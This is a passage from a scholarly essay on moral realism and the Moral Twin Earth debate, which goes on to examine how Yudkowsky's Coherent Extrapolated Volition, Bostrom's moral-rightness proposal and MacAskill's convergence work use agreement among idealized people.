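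Ordinary speakers may not know what settles whether two words share a meaning. Dowell borrows an account of this from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose example is beavers slapping the water with their tails. Most splashes are false alarms, but a splash still means danger because taking cover is useful to the other beavers only when there is danger. The signal works even if no beaver knows this. On this kind of theory, what Elsa and Theo mean depends partly on what has kept their words in use, which they may never have studied.

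Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, gives other reasons to distrust intuitions about the case. Putnam changes only the chemistry of one liquid, while Horgan and Timmons change the properties behind many moral words at once. People also care about morality, which makes it hard to consider these words dispassionately. And the case raises two questions, whether the words refer to the same property and whether the speakers can disagree. Geirsson's own intuition is that the words refer to different properties but the speakers can still disagree.

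In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) finds it obvious that he disagrees with his colleagues but has no firm intuition about whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about human sacrifice. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions behind their argument from a similar attempt to discredit them.

Dowell's argument defends causal regulation well, but it doesn't show that Elsa and Theo disagree. Dowell accepts that if their words track different properties, as the example stipulates, the two may not contradict each other, even if they seem to. A realist who wants to say that one of two idealized groups is right and the other wrong still has to show that both are talking about the same thing.

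### Whether both planets refer to the same property

One way to show this is to deny that "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the property causes people to use the word and their use of it gives them knowledge of the property. Even if fool's gold causes most uses of "gold" in some mining town, "gold" need not refer to fool's gold there. Horgan and Timmons would therefore have to describe both what causes the inhabitants of each planet to say "right" and what they can find out by using it.

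David Merli makes the related complaint in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that Horgan and Timmons describe the two planets in too little detail, and that their example loses its force once someone fills in the rest. One detail that matters is whether the two planets would ever come to agree. If Theo's people would change their minds after seeing a few riots, it is natural to think they were talking about the same thing as Elsa's people all along. If nothing would ever change their minds, Elsa might wonder whether "right" is a good translation of their word. Merli also argues that taking the stipulations seriously gives us reason to revise our first impression that the two sides disagree.

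Brink tried to improve on Boyd's theory in his 2001 article. He worried that it would require people to settle disputes about what moral words refer to by studying the history of those words instead of by moral reasoning. As Geirsson explains, Brink proposed that a property regulates a person's use of a moral word if that use would depend on the person's beliefs about the property once all their beliefs were in "dialectical equilibrium", a state much like reflective equilibrium. This makes moral reasoning relevant again, but it also makes reference depend on where that reasoning would lead. If Elsa would end up a consequentialist and Theo a Kantian, they would be referring to different properties. Brink's proposal therefore cannot explain how people who would never agree share a subject.

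Another idea, called reference magnetism, is that words tend to refer to natural properties, which are those that mark real divisions in the world. Suppose miners apply "gold" to all the gold they find and also to a little pyrite. Plausibly, their word refers only to gold, because gold is a more unified kind than gold-or-pyrite, and the miners are wrong about the pyrite. Similarly, if one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, "right" might refer to it on both planets even though another property fits one planet's usage better. Mark van Roojen has proposed using this idea to answer Horgan and Timmons.

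If this worked, Elsa and Theo would share a subject however long they disagreed. But the people on at least one planet would be badly wrong about what their own word applies to, and even idealized agents there might never find out. A realist would also need a reason to believe such a property exists. Boyd's cluster of human goods is a candidate, because causal mechanisms hold it together, but it would not help if the goods could form two equally stable clusters.

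Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, derives shared reference from a theory of interpretation instead. On this theory, as Dogramaci describes it, the correct interpretation of people is the one that makes their beliefs and actions most rational. Both planets use "right" to decide what to do, so the correct interpretation might assign the word the same meaning on both. Dogramaci objects that the rationality of people's moral beliefs depends on their evidence, and nobody has settled what counts as evidence in ethics. If the evidence is people's moral intuitions, and the two planets' intuitions already involve different concepts, the correct interpretation will assign different concepts to their beliefs too.

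Boyd's definition of reference limits how much two groups can disagree about the same property. If human needs regulate "good" in two societies, each society's claims about what is good tend to become approximately true of those needs, so the two should increasingly agree. They could still argue indefinitely about hard cases, such as Anna and Ben's quarantine. But if two groups knew all the non-moral facts and still disagreed about nearly everything they called good, it would be hard to believe that the same property regulated both groups' use of the word.

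### Disagreeing without a shared property

Geirsson accepts that the planets' words refer to different properties but denies that this rules out disagreement. He distinguishes what a word refers to from what a person uses it to refer to. Suppose Phil is at a party holding a martini glass that contains only water, and the one person drinking a martini is standing behind him. A guest sees Phil and says that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. You reply that Phil is shorter than that. You and the guest disagree about Phil, although the guest's description does not fit him.

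Geirsson thinks visitors to Putnam's Twin Earth could likewise argue with the inhabitants about what is wrong with the "water" in a river where salmon are dying. Elsa could decide to use "right" for whatever property Theo's people use it for, or gradually pick up their usage by living among them. She and Theo could then disagree about which acts have that property.

This shows that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, but it does not save the disagreement Elsa and Theo seemed to have at first. If Elsa adopts Theo's use of "right", she is asking whether framing the man has the property that regulates Theo's word. In the example it does not, so she should admit that Theo is correct.

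Another problem arises if Elsa, after thirty years on Moral Twin Earth, says she used to be wrong about framing innocent people. If "right" now refers to a different property in her speech, her earlier judgment may have been true, and her new one does not contradict it. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* raises a related difficulty, arguing that causal theories cannot easily explain when two of one person's normative thoughts have the same content.

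David Copp suggests that two words can share a meaning but not a reference. As Geirsson explains, Copp thinks the function of a substance may settle what "milk" means, so "milk" could be the best translation of a foreign word for a slightly different liquid. "Right" could likewise be the best translation of Theo's word, because both words guide people's conduct. Geirsson answers that the best available translation may not be good enough. If all our fuel and lubricants came from soybeans, our descendants might still call them "oil", but they would not be talking about the same substance as we are. Horgan and Timmons (2000) reply in *Copping out on moral twin earth* that Copp's efforts only help to reveal how serious the problem is.

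Copp's suggestion also faces a simpler difficulty. The word "I" has the same meaning for everyone but refers to whoever uses it. When Elsa says "I am hungry" and Theo says "I am not hungry", they do not disagree. So even if "right" has the same meaning on both planets, Elsa and Theo might not contradict each other.

The most convincing explanation of why Elsa and Theo seem to disagree is that they conflict over what to do. Elsa would vote to frame the man and Theo would vote against it, and the council cannot do both. Merli suggests combining naturalistic realism about moral judgments with expressivism about the last "ought" a person reaches before acting. Elsa's last "ought" would then express her decision rather than describe a fact, and her moral judgment could be compatible with Theo's even though their decisions conflict. This view preserves moral facts, but accepting it means conceding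 to the non-cognitivist that Elsa and Theo's conflict is not about those facts.

Geirsson defends Boyd against Horgan and Timmons, but he thinks causal regulation fails for other reasons. In an example he takes from Kripke, explorers find animals that look just like tigers but turn out to be reptiles. Geirsson argues that Boyd has to call them tigers, because the visible features they share with real tigers regulate our use of the word. Likewise, he argues that in an imagined world where a counterfeit lies everywhere that gold lies in ours, Boyd would have to call the counterfeit gold.

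Neither example is decisive. Boyd counts deference to experts among the mechanisms that regulate a word, and zoologists would soon correct anyone who called the reptiles tigers. In the gold example, people in the imagined world might use their word "gold" for the counterfeit, but real gold has regulated ours. The examples still point to a difficulty for Boyd's account of moral words. Most people accept zoologists as the experts on tigers, but they agree much less about who the moral experts are. If Elsa's people defer to economists and Theo's people defer to priests, different properties could end up regulating "right" on the two planets.

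### Boyd on communities with different moral facts

Boyd considered a somewhat similar possibility before Horgan and Timmons. At the end of his 1988 paper, he describes what he thinks is the most plausible way for moral realism to turn out to be false. Suppose human goods could fit together in only two stable ways. One might favor close families at the expense of personal independence, and the other might do the reverse. Fixed features of human nature would force people to choose between them, so no political or economic progress could remove the need to choose. Most hard moral disputes would then arise because people were relying on one of these moralities without realizing it, or were trying to combine the best of both. To resolve these disputes, people would have to distinguish two senses of "good".

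In this situation, the truth of some moral beliefs would also depend on whether people had adopted them. A community that taught children to value close families would raise adults who felt a stronger need for family life. It might then be true that grown children there should live near their parents, partly because people had believed this for generations.

Boyd argues that the moral facts would still be independent of belief in the sense that matters to realists. A rumor that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by making its customers withdraw their money. But the bank's inability to pay its customers makes it true that it has failed, and anyone who still thinks it is sound is mistaken. Boyd thinks moral beliefs would similarly influence moral facts by influencing what people need. Constructivists, by contrast, hold that moral truth depends logically on what people accept. On Boyd's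 view, everyone in the family-centered community could still be wrong about what its members needed.

"Good" would then refer partly to each of two properties. Boyd, following the philosopher Hartry Field, calls this partial denotation. "Jade" is a familiar example. People used the word for centuries before anyone discovered that they were applying it to two different minerals. Some claims about jade are true of both minerals and some are true of only one, but this does not make facts about jade a matter of opinion.

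Boyd therefore thinks moral realism would fail only in a fairly uninteresting sense, because members of each community would still be discovering facts about their own form of goodness.

### Street, Williamson and the question of what to do

Boyd's communities live under different moral arrangements but have the same human nature. Sharon Street's 2006 objection to Cornell realism concerns communities that might differ much more. Evolution could have led people to praise infanticide, for example, or to value plants above human beings. Their word "good" could then have referred to something else. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, quotes Street's conclusion that "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" would determine whose sense of the word was better.

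Timothy Williamson replies to Street in *Good as Usual* (2025). Even if two communities use "good" for different properties and so do not disagree, he sees no reason to conclude that either fails to state mind-independent truths. People's attitudes help to determine which property their word picks out, but something like this is true of any word. He adds that the communities could still disagree about whose distinction is more natural.

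Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson on this point and cites Boyd's remark that the facts in each community would be independent of belief. But Boyd was describing a situation in which he thought ordinary moral realism would be false. His remark supports the claim that each community would be stating facts, but it does not show that moral realists would have everything they wanted.

Dogramaci uses a similar idea to answer another of Street's arguments. Street argues that if *n* groups contradict one another about morality and none has better evidence than the rest, each has at most a 1-in-*n* chance of being right, or 0.1 percent for 1,000 groups. She compares a realist who claims to know the moral truth to someone who assumes they have won a lottery. Dogramaci points out that her argument works only if the groups contradict one another. If each has its own moral concepts, all 1,000 could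 be right. An Aztec who said that priests were permitted to cut out a victim's heart and an Egyptian who said they weren't could both be right, because they would be using different concepts of permission.

Dogramaci denies that this is relativism. According to Street's relativism, whether Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people depends on his own attitudes, so he might have no reason to stop. On Dogramaci's view, a community's practices determine what its word "reason" means, but its claims about reasons are not about the community, just as "snow is white" is not about English, even though English gives it its meaning. We can therefore truly say that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, whatever his attitudes are.

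A critic could object that we were then lucky to have our moral concepts and not ones that praise infanticide. Dogramaci replies that there is no fact about which moral concepts are right beyond what we can say using our own word "right". This reply is consistent, but Theo's people could make the same reply using their own word.

Clarke-Doane thinks this is why Williamson's realism, though true, is not enough. Suppose Elsa and Theo learn everything about both properties. They now agree that they *ought* to frame the man, in Elsa's sense, and that they *ought-twin* not to, in Theo's sense. They no longer disagree about any fact, but they still have to decide whether to frame him. Elsa can say that they ought to do what they ought to do, and Theo can reply that they ought-twin to do what they ought-twin to do. Establishing that everyone on both planets actually refers to Elsa's property would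 not help them decide, because this would be a discovery about language.

Clarke-Doane thinks it would also not help to find out that Elsa's property is more natural. He takes an example from Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word might pick out a more natural property because the foods its members like all contain a certain chemical element, but this would not show that they had better taste.

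Clarke-Doane also denies that motivational externalism answers his argument. Elsa might be willing to do whatever she concludes she should do and still wonder which kind of "ought" to follow. He thinks this question remains open on any theory that takes moral judgments to state facts. A non-cognitivist can avoid it by treating "what ought I to do?" as the same question as "what shall I do?", which a person answers by making a decision.

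Since Clarke-Doane's argument applies even if everyone shares one moral property, it gives no special reason to prefer a realism that requires convergence. If the argument succeeds, Enoch would lose one of the main reasons for believing in normative facts, which is that people need them to decide what to do. Railton would lose less, because he already accepts that Knave can know his attitude is unjust and sensibly ask why he should care.

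### One subject or several sets of moral facts

A realist who gives up the convergence thesis can try to explain how groups that would never agree still refer to the same property. One explanation is that the same human needs regulate how both groups use their words, in which case the realist should expect fully informed people to agree about a good deal. Another is that both words refer to the same property because it is especially natural. The groups could then disagree about nearly everything, but the realist would have to accept that some people could know every non-moral fact, reason perfectly, and still be permanently wrong about what is right.

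The alternative is to accept several sets of moral facts, one for each group's words. These facts could all be stance-independent, since people could be wrong about what their own words apply to. But then the groups would not be disagreeing about morality, and no group could be right where another was wrong. Many people would call this relativism. Harman, who long defended relativism, wrote in 2019 that he had learned from Sturgeon and Boyd to treat it as a version of Cornell realism.

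Which option is more plausible depends on the groups. White southerners and northerners in the United States speak the same language and have argued about right and wrong for centuries, so causal regulation gives us good reason to think they contradict each other about killing over an insult. Aztecs and ancient Egyptians never met, but they could still have shared a subject if, as Boyd thinks, the same human needs shaped how both groups used their moral words.

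## How extrapolated-volition proposals use agreement

Someone who has to decide on behalf of many people can use their agreement without first settling what "right" refers to. If all the guests at a dinner want to eat outside, their agreement makes it reasonable for the host to set the table in the garden, even if the host doesn't think they have discovered a moral fact.

The best-known proposal to guide AI by people's idealized wishes uses agreement in much this way. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that if programmers could give a superintelligent AI any goal they chose, it should begin by acting on the "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) of humankind. He mostly does not treat agreement as a sign that people's extrapolated wishes are morally correct, though readers sometimes assume that he does.

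### From decisions to volitions

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition* is for box B. Fred is in much the same position as Lonnie asking for milk.

Most questions would take more than one missing fact to answer. The AI would therefore build a detailed model of each person's mind and predict what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic".

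More knowledge and faster thinking are close to what Railton gives Lonnie-Plus, but making people more like who they wish they were goes further. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI examines his mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

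Railton's idealization might leave Fred's hatred in place, while Yudkowsky's dynamic reduces it because Fred himself wants to be rid of it, regardless of what the programmers think of hatred. A man who enjoyed humiliating people and had no wish to change might stay cruel under either.

Yudkowsky includes growing up together in the extrapolation because people argue with and learn from others as they form their views. He hopes that this makes them kinder, but it also means that the extrapolated people would not reach their conclusions independently.

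### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far an AI could rely on an extrapolated wish, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

*Spread* measures how unpredictable the wish is. Nora's volition would be spread between her village and the city because her preference depended on which of two facts she learned first. Yudkowsky's AI can treat both outcomes as possible and leave the choice open.

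*Muddle* measures inconsistency. A person's wish for a banana is muddled if they would not want the banana once they had it but would complain if they did not get it.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the actual person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. Fred might need this before he gave up his plan to kill Steve. At a long distance, they would find the volition incomprehensible.

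Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend should act only on the friend's short-distance volition, because they are bad at predicting what the friend would want and too eager to interfere for the friend's own good. He allows an AI to look further, but wants it to be more cautious about acting on what it finds there.

### What the AI does when wishes conflict

Yudkowsky calls wishes coherent when many extrapolated people strongly agree, their wishes on the matter are neither muddled nor spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. This differs from a majority vote. He says a weak, muddled preference shared by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent.

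He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Suppose we multiply the number of people on each side by the strength and clarity of their wish, with clarity running from 0 to 1. In a town of 100 people, 60 want a festival with strength 1 and clarity 0.5, which gives 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. Ten oppose it with strength 5 and clarity 1, which gives 10 × 5 × 1 = 50. The rest do not care. The opponents win although the supporters outnumber them six to one.

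Yudkowsky also thinks that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. Suppose the AI acts only if support is at least three times as great as opposition. Even if the supporters' wishes were perfectly clear, their total would rise only to 60. That is more than the opposition's 50 but far short of the 150 they would need, so the AI would not arrange the festival.

The standard is lower for preventing things than for bringing them about, especially when the wish is distant. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent probability that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He does not think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

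Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, an early version of the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the project should fail visibly and safely.

Anna and Ben, the two theorists who weighted health and autonomy differently, agree on opening the free clinic but disagree about the strict quarantine. If the AI treated their rankings as wishes and applied this caution, it would open the clinic and impose no quarantine, as Ben wanted. Requiring agreement before acting therefore isn't neutral between them, because it favors whoever prefers what will happen if the AI doesn't act.

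Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules within two days of writing them. He had been describing both the AI's first step and a world pleasant to live in, and he decided that the rules linking coherence to influence belonged mainly to the second. If the AI started with a rule requiring compromise, people might have to compromise even about whether to abolish that rule. He therefore preferred to let a sufficiently strong consensus rewrite the whole system. CEV was meant to determine what arrangement people would want, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all.

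### Agreement as permission to act

Yudkowsky wants to consult everyone mainly because he considers it fair. He thinks the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he asks what advice he would give to members of al-Qaeda who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would ignore advice to give it secular values, just as he would ignore advice to have it follow the Qur'an. But both sides could accept advice to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, since each side expects that people who knew more would come to share its views. The argument requires only that neither side could propose a rule more favorable to itself and expect the other to follow it, not that the outcome would be morally correct.

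He also says that CEV "has no moral authority". If he disagreed with its output, he would consider that he might have missed something, but also that the extrapolation might be wrong or that a different starting procedure might have given a different result. He would not feel obliged to change his opinion. He adds that the AI would look for actions acceptable across a range of predicted outcomes, and such an action might not match any actual person's best judgment.

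Yudkowsky describes a case in which people would agree on something terrible. Suppose only 20 percent of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The others might support a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm anyone who voted for it. He calls this "a real possibility". When a questioner objects that some rights should not depend on a vote, he answers that he does not trust himself to list them, and that if he wrote down ten he would get at least three wrong. He offers two safeguards instead. The programmers may refuse to run the system, and they might appoint a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. These safeguards would be unnecessary if coherence showed that a wish was right.

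His advice for dealing with disagreement also suggests that he is not testing for moral truth. If people's wishes fail to cohere, he would let the AI try extrapolating further or try a second order of evaluation, as long as it searched only a few settings. This is a sensible way to look for something people could jointly want. It would be a poor test of moral truth, much as physicists would learn little from the agreement of three counters they had adjusted to match.

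Yudkowsky gives moral weight to what a single person would think after extrapolation. Asked why anyone should care about extrapolated volitions, he says he can only take the reply he would give if he knew more and had grown as he hopes to, and "call it the right answer". He also wants extrapolation to reveal modern practices that our future selves would condemn as we condemn slavery. He thinks extrapolation improves each person's judgment, and agreement between people determines how far an AI may act on those judgments for everyone. Extrapolation would find any moral argument so compelling that every open-minded person had to accept it, but he doubts that one exists.

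He nevertheless expects some coherence. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation would weaken all of these. He also thinks kindness adds up across people in a way that hatred does not. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted good things for everyone. This gives him some reason to expect agreement about relieving obvious suffering, but less reason to expect it in a dispute like Anna and Ben's, in which both already want everyone to do well.

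Later descriptions of CEV also emphasize support. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the task as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and replacing the AI's code with whatever has the most coherent support among them. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says that a superintelligence based on CEV would act to the extent that most extrapolated people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

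The Arbital entry also calls CEV the ideal or "normative" thing to do with a superintelligence, if its makers could align it perfectly. This doesn't imply that coherent wishes must be correct, though it may be one source of that idea. CEV could be the right procedure to use even if it sometimes gave wrong results, just as a constitution can be the right one for a country to adopt even if legislators sometimes pass bad laws under it.

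### Yudkowsky on what "right" means

Yudkowsky set out his views about moral truth four years later in a blog post, *The Meaning of Right*. He describes a simple machine that saves children's lives. A child is tied to a railroad track, and pressing a button pulls a string, which flips a switch that stops the train. The machine works backward from outcomes in which the child lives, labels the switch, the string and the button as things that lead to the child's survival, and then presses the button.

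Yudkowsky thinks that people apply the label "right" in a broadly similar way, but use a much more complicated standard. It includes whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, as well as the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. Nobody could write the whole standard down, so people use it without being able to define it.

On this account, an act can be right whatever people currently think. Yudkowsky imagines being given a pill that makes him want to kill. Killing would still be wrong, because his word "right" refers to a particular standard and not to whatever he wants at the time. He compares rightness to a mathematical property. A group of 17 objects leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and anyone who says the remainder is 3 is mistaken, even though the objects carry no physical mark of the remainder.

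Agreement between people does not make an act right on this view either. Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie. One is a psychopath who insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky denies that fairness is whatever everyone thinks is fair, and holds that each person should get a third even if the psychopath never accepts this. The other two might have to bargain with the psychopath, but Yudkowsky distinguishes bargaining from coming to agree about values.

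Yudkowsky's view is close to Boyd's Cornell realism. Both think that goodness consists of many natural properties, that moral words resist definition, and that a whole society can be wrong about what is good. Both accept that morality depends on what human beings are like, much as what is healthy for an animal depends on what kind of animal it is. They also think that other minds might be indifferent to human morality. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips.

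Boyd and Yudkowsky differ about what connects moral words to the natural properties they refer to. For Boyd, human needs regulate how people use "good", so even a person's fully considered standards could fail to match what people need. For Yudkowsky, a speaker's own standards determine what "right" refers to, so someone who had heard every argument and made no mistakes could hardly be wrong about what they call right, insofar as their extrapolated view is definite.

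This makes disagreement between idealized people more troubling for Yudkowsky than for Boyd. If Dan and Dana would still disagree about drugs after hearing every argument, they have different standards and use "right" to refer to different things, which puts them in the same position as Elsa and Theo. Yudkowsky assumes that he and his readers are usually referring to the same standard. His reasons are that human minds are built alike and that people share a liking for symmetry, simplicity and rules that apply to everyone. These are good reasons to expect some overlap, especially about cases like the pie, but they don't come close to showing that humans share one complete standard.

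There may not be one complete standard even for a single person. Someone unsure how much independence matters compared with family life could learn every relevant fact about both and remain unsure, because there may be several equally good ways to make their conflicting reactions consistent. A Cornell realist can instead ask which arrangement better supports the other human goods. If one does, that answer doesn't depend on the procedure a programmer chooses for extrapolating the person's wishes.

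### Agreement as what makes something right

Ideal-advisor theories of morality, such as those Adler studies, and Michael Smith's 1994 theory give agreement a larger role than CEV does. On these theories, there may be no definite moral fact if idealized agents disagree. Under CEV, such disagreement means that the AI lacks permission to act, but one side could still be right.

CEV resembles ideal-advisor theories because both ask what people would want if they knew more. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the LessWrong article in which crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser proposed a parliament of extrapolated selves, explains why the resemblance is misleading. A comment on the article summarizes its point by calling ideal-advisor theories "metaphysical", meaning they try to say what being good consists in, and CEV "epistemic". Another comment describes the task as finding a way to produce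 reliable advice about what to do that is specific enough for programmers to implement and covers requests people might later regret.

The two projects have different aims, so they can fail in different ways. A theory of what makes something a heap of sand *should* be vague, because no exact number of grains marks where a heap begins. Likewise, it may be correct for a theory of a person's good to give no verdict when two lives are hard to compare. But a machine that sorts piles of sand needs a rule for borderline cases, even if the rule is partly arbitrary. The parliament is such a rule for Nora's many extrapolated selves.

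The same article covers only *personal* CEV, which extrapolates one individual, so the agreement it deals with is between versions of the same person. If most of Nora's extrapolated selves would choose the village, that would be a good reason to recommend it to her, but it would not settle whether her sister ought to move there too.

### Aiming at moral truth directly

If moral facts exist, a programmer might want an AI to act on them rather than on what people would wish for. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a proposal he calls "moral rightness", which gives an AI the goal of doing what is morally right and relies on its greater intelligence to work out what that is. He suggests that if moral realism is false, the AI could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

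Under this proposal, the AI would aim to do what is right, whether or not people agree about it. It might treat agreement among informed people as evidence about what is right, but it could also conclude that they were all mistaken. Bostrom sees it as an advantage that programmers would not have to decide how much coherence to require or how easily a majority could overrule a minority. The AI would also still aim to do right if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be monstrous.

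The disadvantage is that people might hate the result. If the correct moral theory required creating as much pleasure as possible, the AI might replace humanity with something better at feeling pleasure. Bostrom therefore also considers a weaker goal, under which the AI would rule out morally impermissible options and use agreement, in the form of humanity's CEV, to choose among the rest.

The proposal also depends on what kind of moral realism is true. If Boyd's view is correct, the AI might find that neither policy in the quarantine case is the right one. If "right" refers to different properties in different communities, the programmers would first have to decide which community's sense of the word they were using.

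### Agreement as evidence that a question has an answer

Agreement could also be evidence about whether Railton's account of rightness is precise enough to count as realism. Railton does not settle, for example, whether creating an additional happy person counts as a benefit. Someone who wants realism to answer such questions could require one precise theory of what benefits people and how to weigh their interests impartially.

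The test would be whether philosophers converged after reflecting for as long as they liked, with an intelligent AI to advise them and experiments to show how differently they might have thought if they had read other books first. If nearly all of them reached the same detailed theory, that would be strong evidence that the question had one answer. If they settled permanently on different theories, a supporter of the test would conclude that this demanding kind of realism was false.

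Rightness would still depend on what served people's interests, so this need not turn Railton's theory into one on which agreement creates moral facts. The philosophers' agreement would show only that "what serves people's interests" was definite enough to have a single meaning. A critic could object that their agreement is just a fact about human psychology. The supporter's best answer is that anyone who wants to do good for others has reason to care about an answer that careful people reach from very different starting points.

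The demand is much stricter than anything Boyd or Railton accepts, since both allow that some moral questions have no determinate answer. It also brings back the convergence thesis, which a Cornell realist can reject. There is good reason to expect the test to fail, because philosophers have several theories of what is good for a person that are each consistent and attractive but contradict one another. It is hard to see what further information would lead everyone to the same theory.

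### Convergence that is accurate and motivating

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss society's future choices in general and do not propose a goal for an AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, but such a future need not be unlikely if people aim for it. They give the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine.

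In his summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill asks how far people will reach moral convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational". Listing accuracy and motivation separately allows for people who converge on a mistake and for people like Knave, who know what is right but do not care. Agreement here is a means of achieving a good future, and it works only if people agree on the right values and act on them.

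Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such convergence will happen, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view might be so alien that people who discovered it would not want to follow it. This doubt assumes something like motivational externalism. If moral realism is false, reflection is unlikely to lead everyone to the same highly specific goal, because people start from such different values.

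They think partial convergence followed by trade is more plausible. Suppose nine landowners want larger estates and have no strong feelings about animals, while a tenth cares mainly about preventing animal suffering. She could give the others part of her land in return for a promise to treat their animals well. All ten would agree to the bargain despite disagreeing about how much animals matter. A few people motivated by the right values might achieve a great deal through such trades.

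Bargaining also makes extortion possible. One of the landowners might threaten to start a cruel farm, which he would not otherwise want, unless the tenth paid him not to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such threats could cancel the gains from trade or leave the world worse than if nobody had bargained. The tenth landowner might agree to pay, but this would show only that she preferred paying to seeing him carry out the threat.

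## What agreement or disagreement after extrapolation would show

Suppose an AI has extrapolated the moral views of a thousand people from all over the world. Most of them saw nothing wrong with raising animals for food before the extrapolation, but nearly all think it is wrong afterwards. They may have discovered a moral fact, or something about the extrapolation or about human beings might have led them to this view whether or not it was correct.

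Realists face a similar question about history, because people now agree more than they used to on some moral issues. Michael Smith supported his 1994 prediction of convergence partly by pointing out that moral argument had already ended some entrenched disagreements. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths. In 2016, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that moral opinion had been growing more liberal for millennia, on war, torture, slavery and much else, and that it had done so because liberalism is correct.

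Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged but denies that this supports realism. He thinks people may have come to agree for "arational" reasons, meaning reasons other than rational debate about what is true.

### Agreement without discovery

Even moral argument can produce agreement for arational reasons. A bad argument can persuade people because the speaker is eloquent or attractive. Hassan cites a study in which young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer from an attractive woman. People may also go along with a majority because they are afraid to stand out. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their judgments of the movement differed widely at first but became more alike when they had to describe it to a group. The two sides may also argue on unequal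 terms. For example, a state that occupies another people's land may spread its own norms and leave that people with fewer means of defending theirs.

People can also come to agree without arguing. Tastes in phones and sneakers have become more alike around the world, but nobody takes this as a sign that consumers are discovering truths about these products. A football team needs everyone to wear the same color, but any color would do, and a society may similarly need a shared rule more than it needs any particular rule. Rulers can also reward or punish people into agreement. From the seventh century onward, non-Muslims in Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert. Converts' descendants grew up with the new norms and held them sincerely.

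Hassan thinks these influences do not explain agreement in science. One reason he gives is that scientists have little fear of dissent because they want to make discoveries and break with accepted views. This seems too generous, since a young scientist may depend on senior colleagues for a job. His better reason is that scientists largely agree about which experiments would settle a dispute. A measurement can therefore show that the majority is wrong even when scientists are afraid to dissent, and ethics has no equally accepted test.

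Realists can reply by citing the direction of change. Brink observed in 1989 that when people changed their attitudes to certain practices after informed reflection, they almost always moved from approval to disapproval. It would be a remarkable coincidence if fashion in one country, fear in another and taxes in a third had all pushed people the same way. Hassan answers that a single arational cause might operate in many places. Shaun Nichols suggests that norms are more likely to survive if they resonate with people's emotions. Nietzsche thought that oppressed people came to value equality and compassion because they resented the powerful and these values protected them. On this view, people might keep extending equality to new groups because doing so protects the weak more effectively.

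Nietzsche's story resembles Railton's account of how neglected groups press for norms that give more weight to their interests. Neither process requires rational debate, but in Railton's theory this pressure tends to bring norms closer to what is right, because what is right depends on everyone's interests. An arational cause can therefore lead people toward the truth, so Hassan asks too much when he requires realists to show that moral argument was responsible.

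The resemblance also limits what Railton can infer from history. Even if there were no moral facts, neglected groups would press for better treatment, and their pressure would change norms. Growing support for equality is therefore only weak evidence that moral facts exist, although someone who already accepts Railton's theory can treat it as evidence about what those facts are.

### What extrapolation would and would not remove

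Hassan writes about the views of ordinary people and says his arguments do not obviously apply to moral philosophers. Some of the causes he describes would also have less influence on extrapolated people. An attractive speaker would not sway someone who reasoned without error, and nobody would have to pay a tax for giving the wrong answer.

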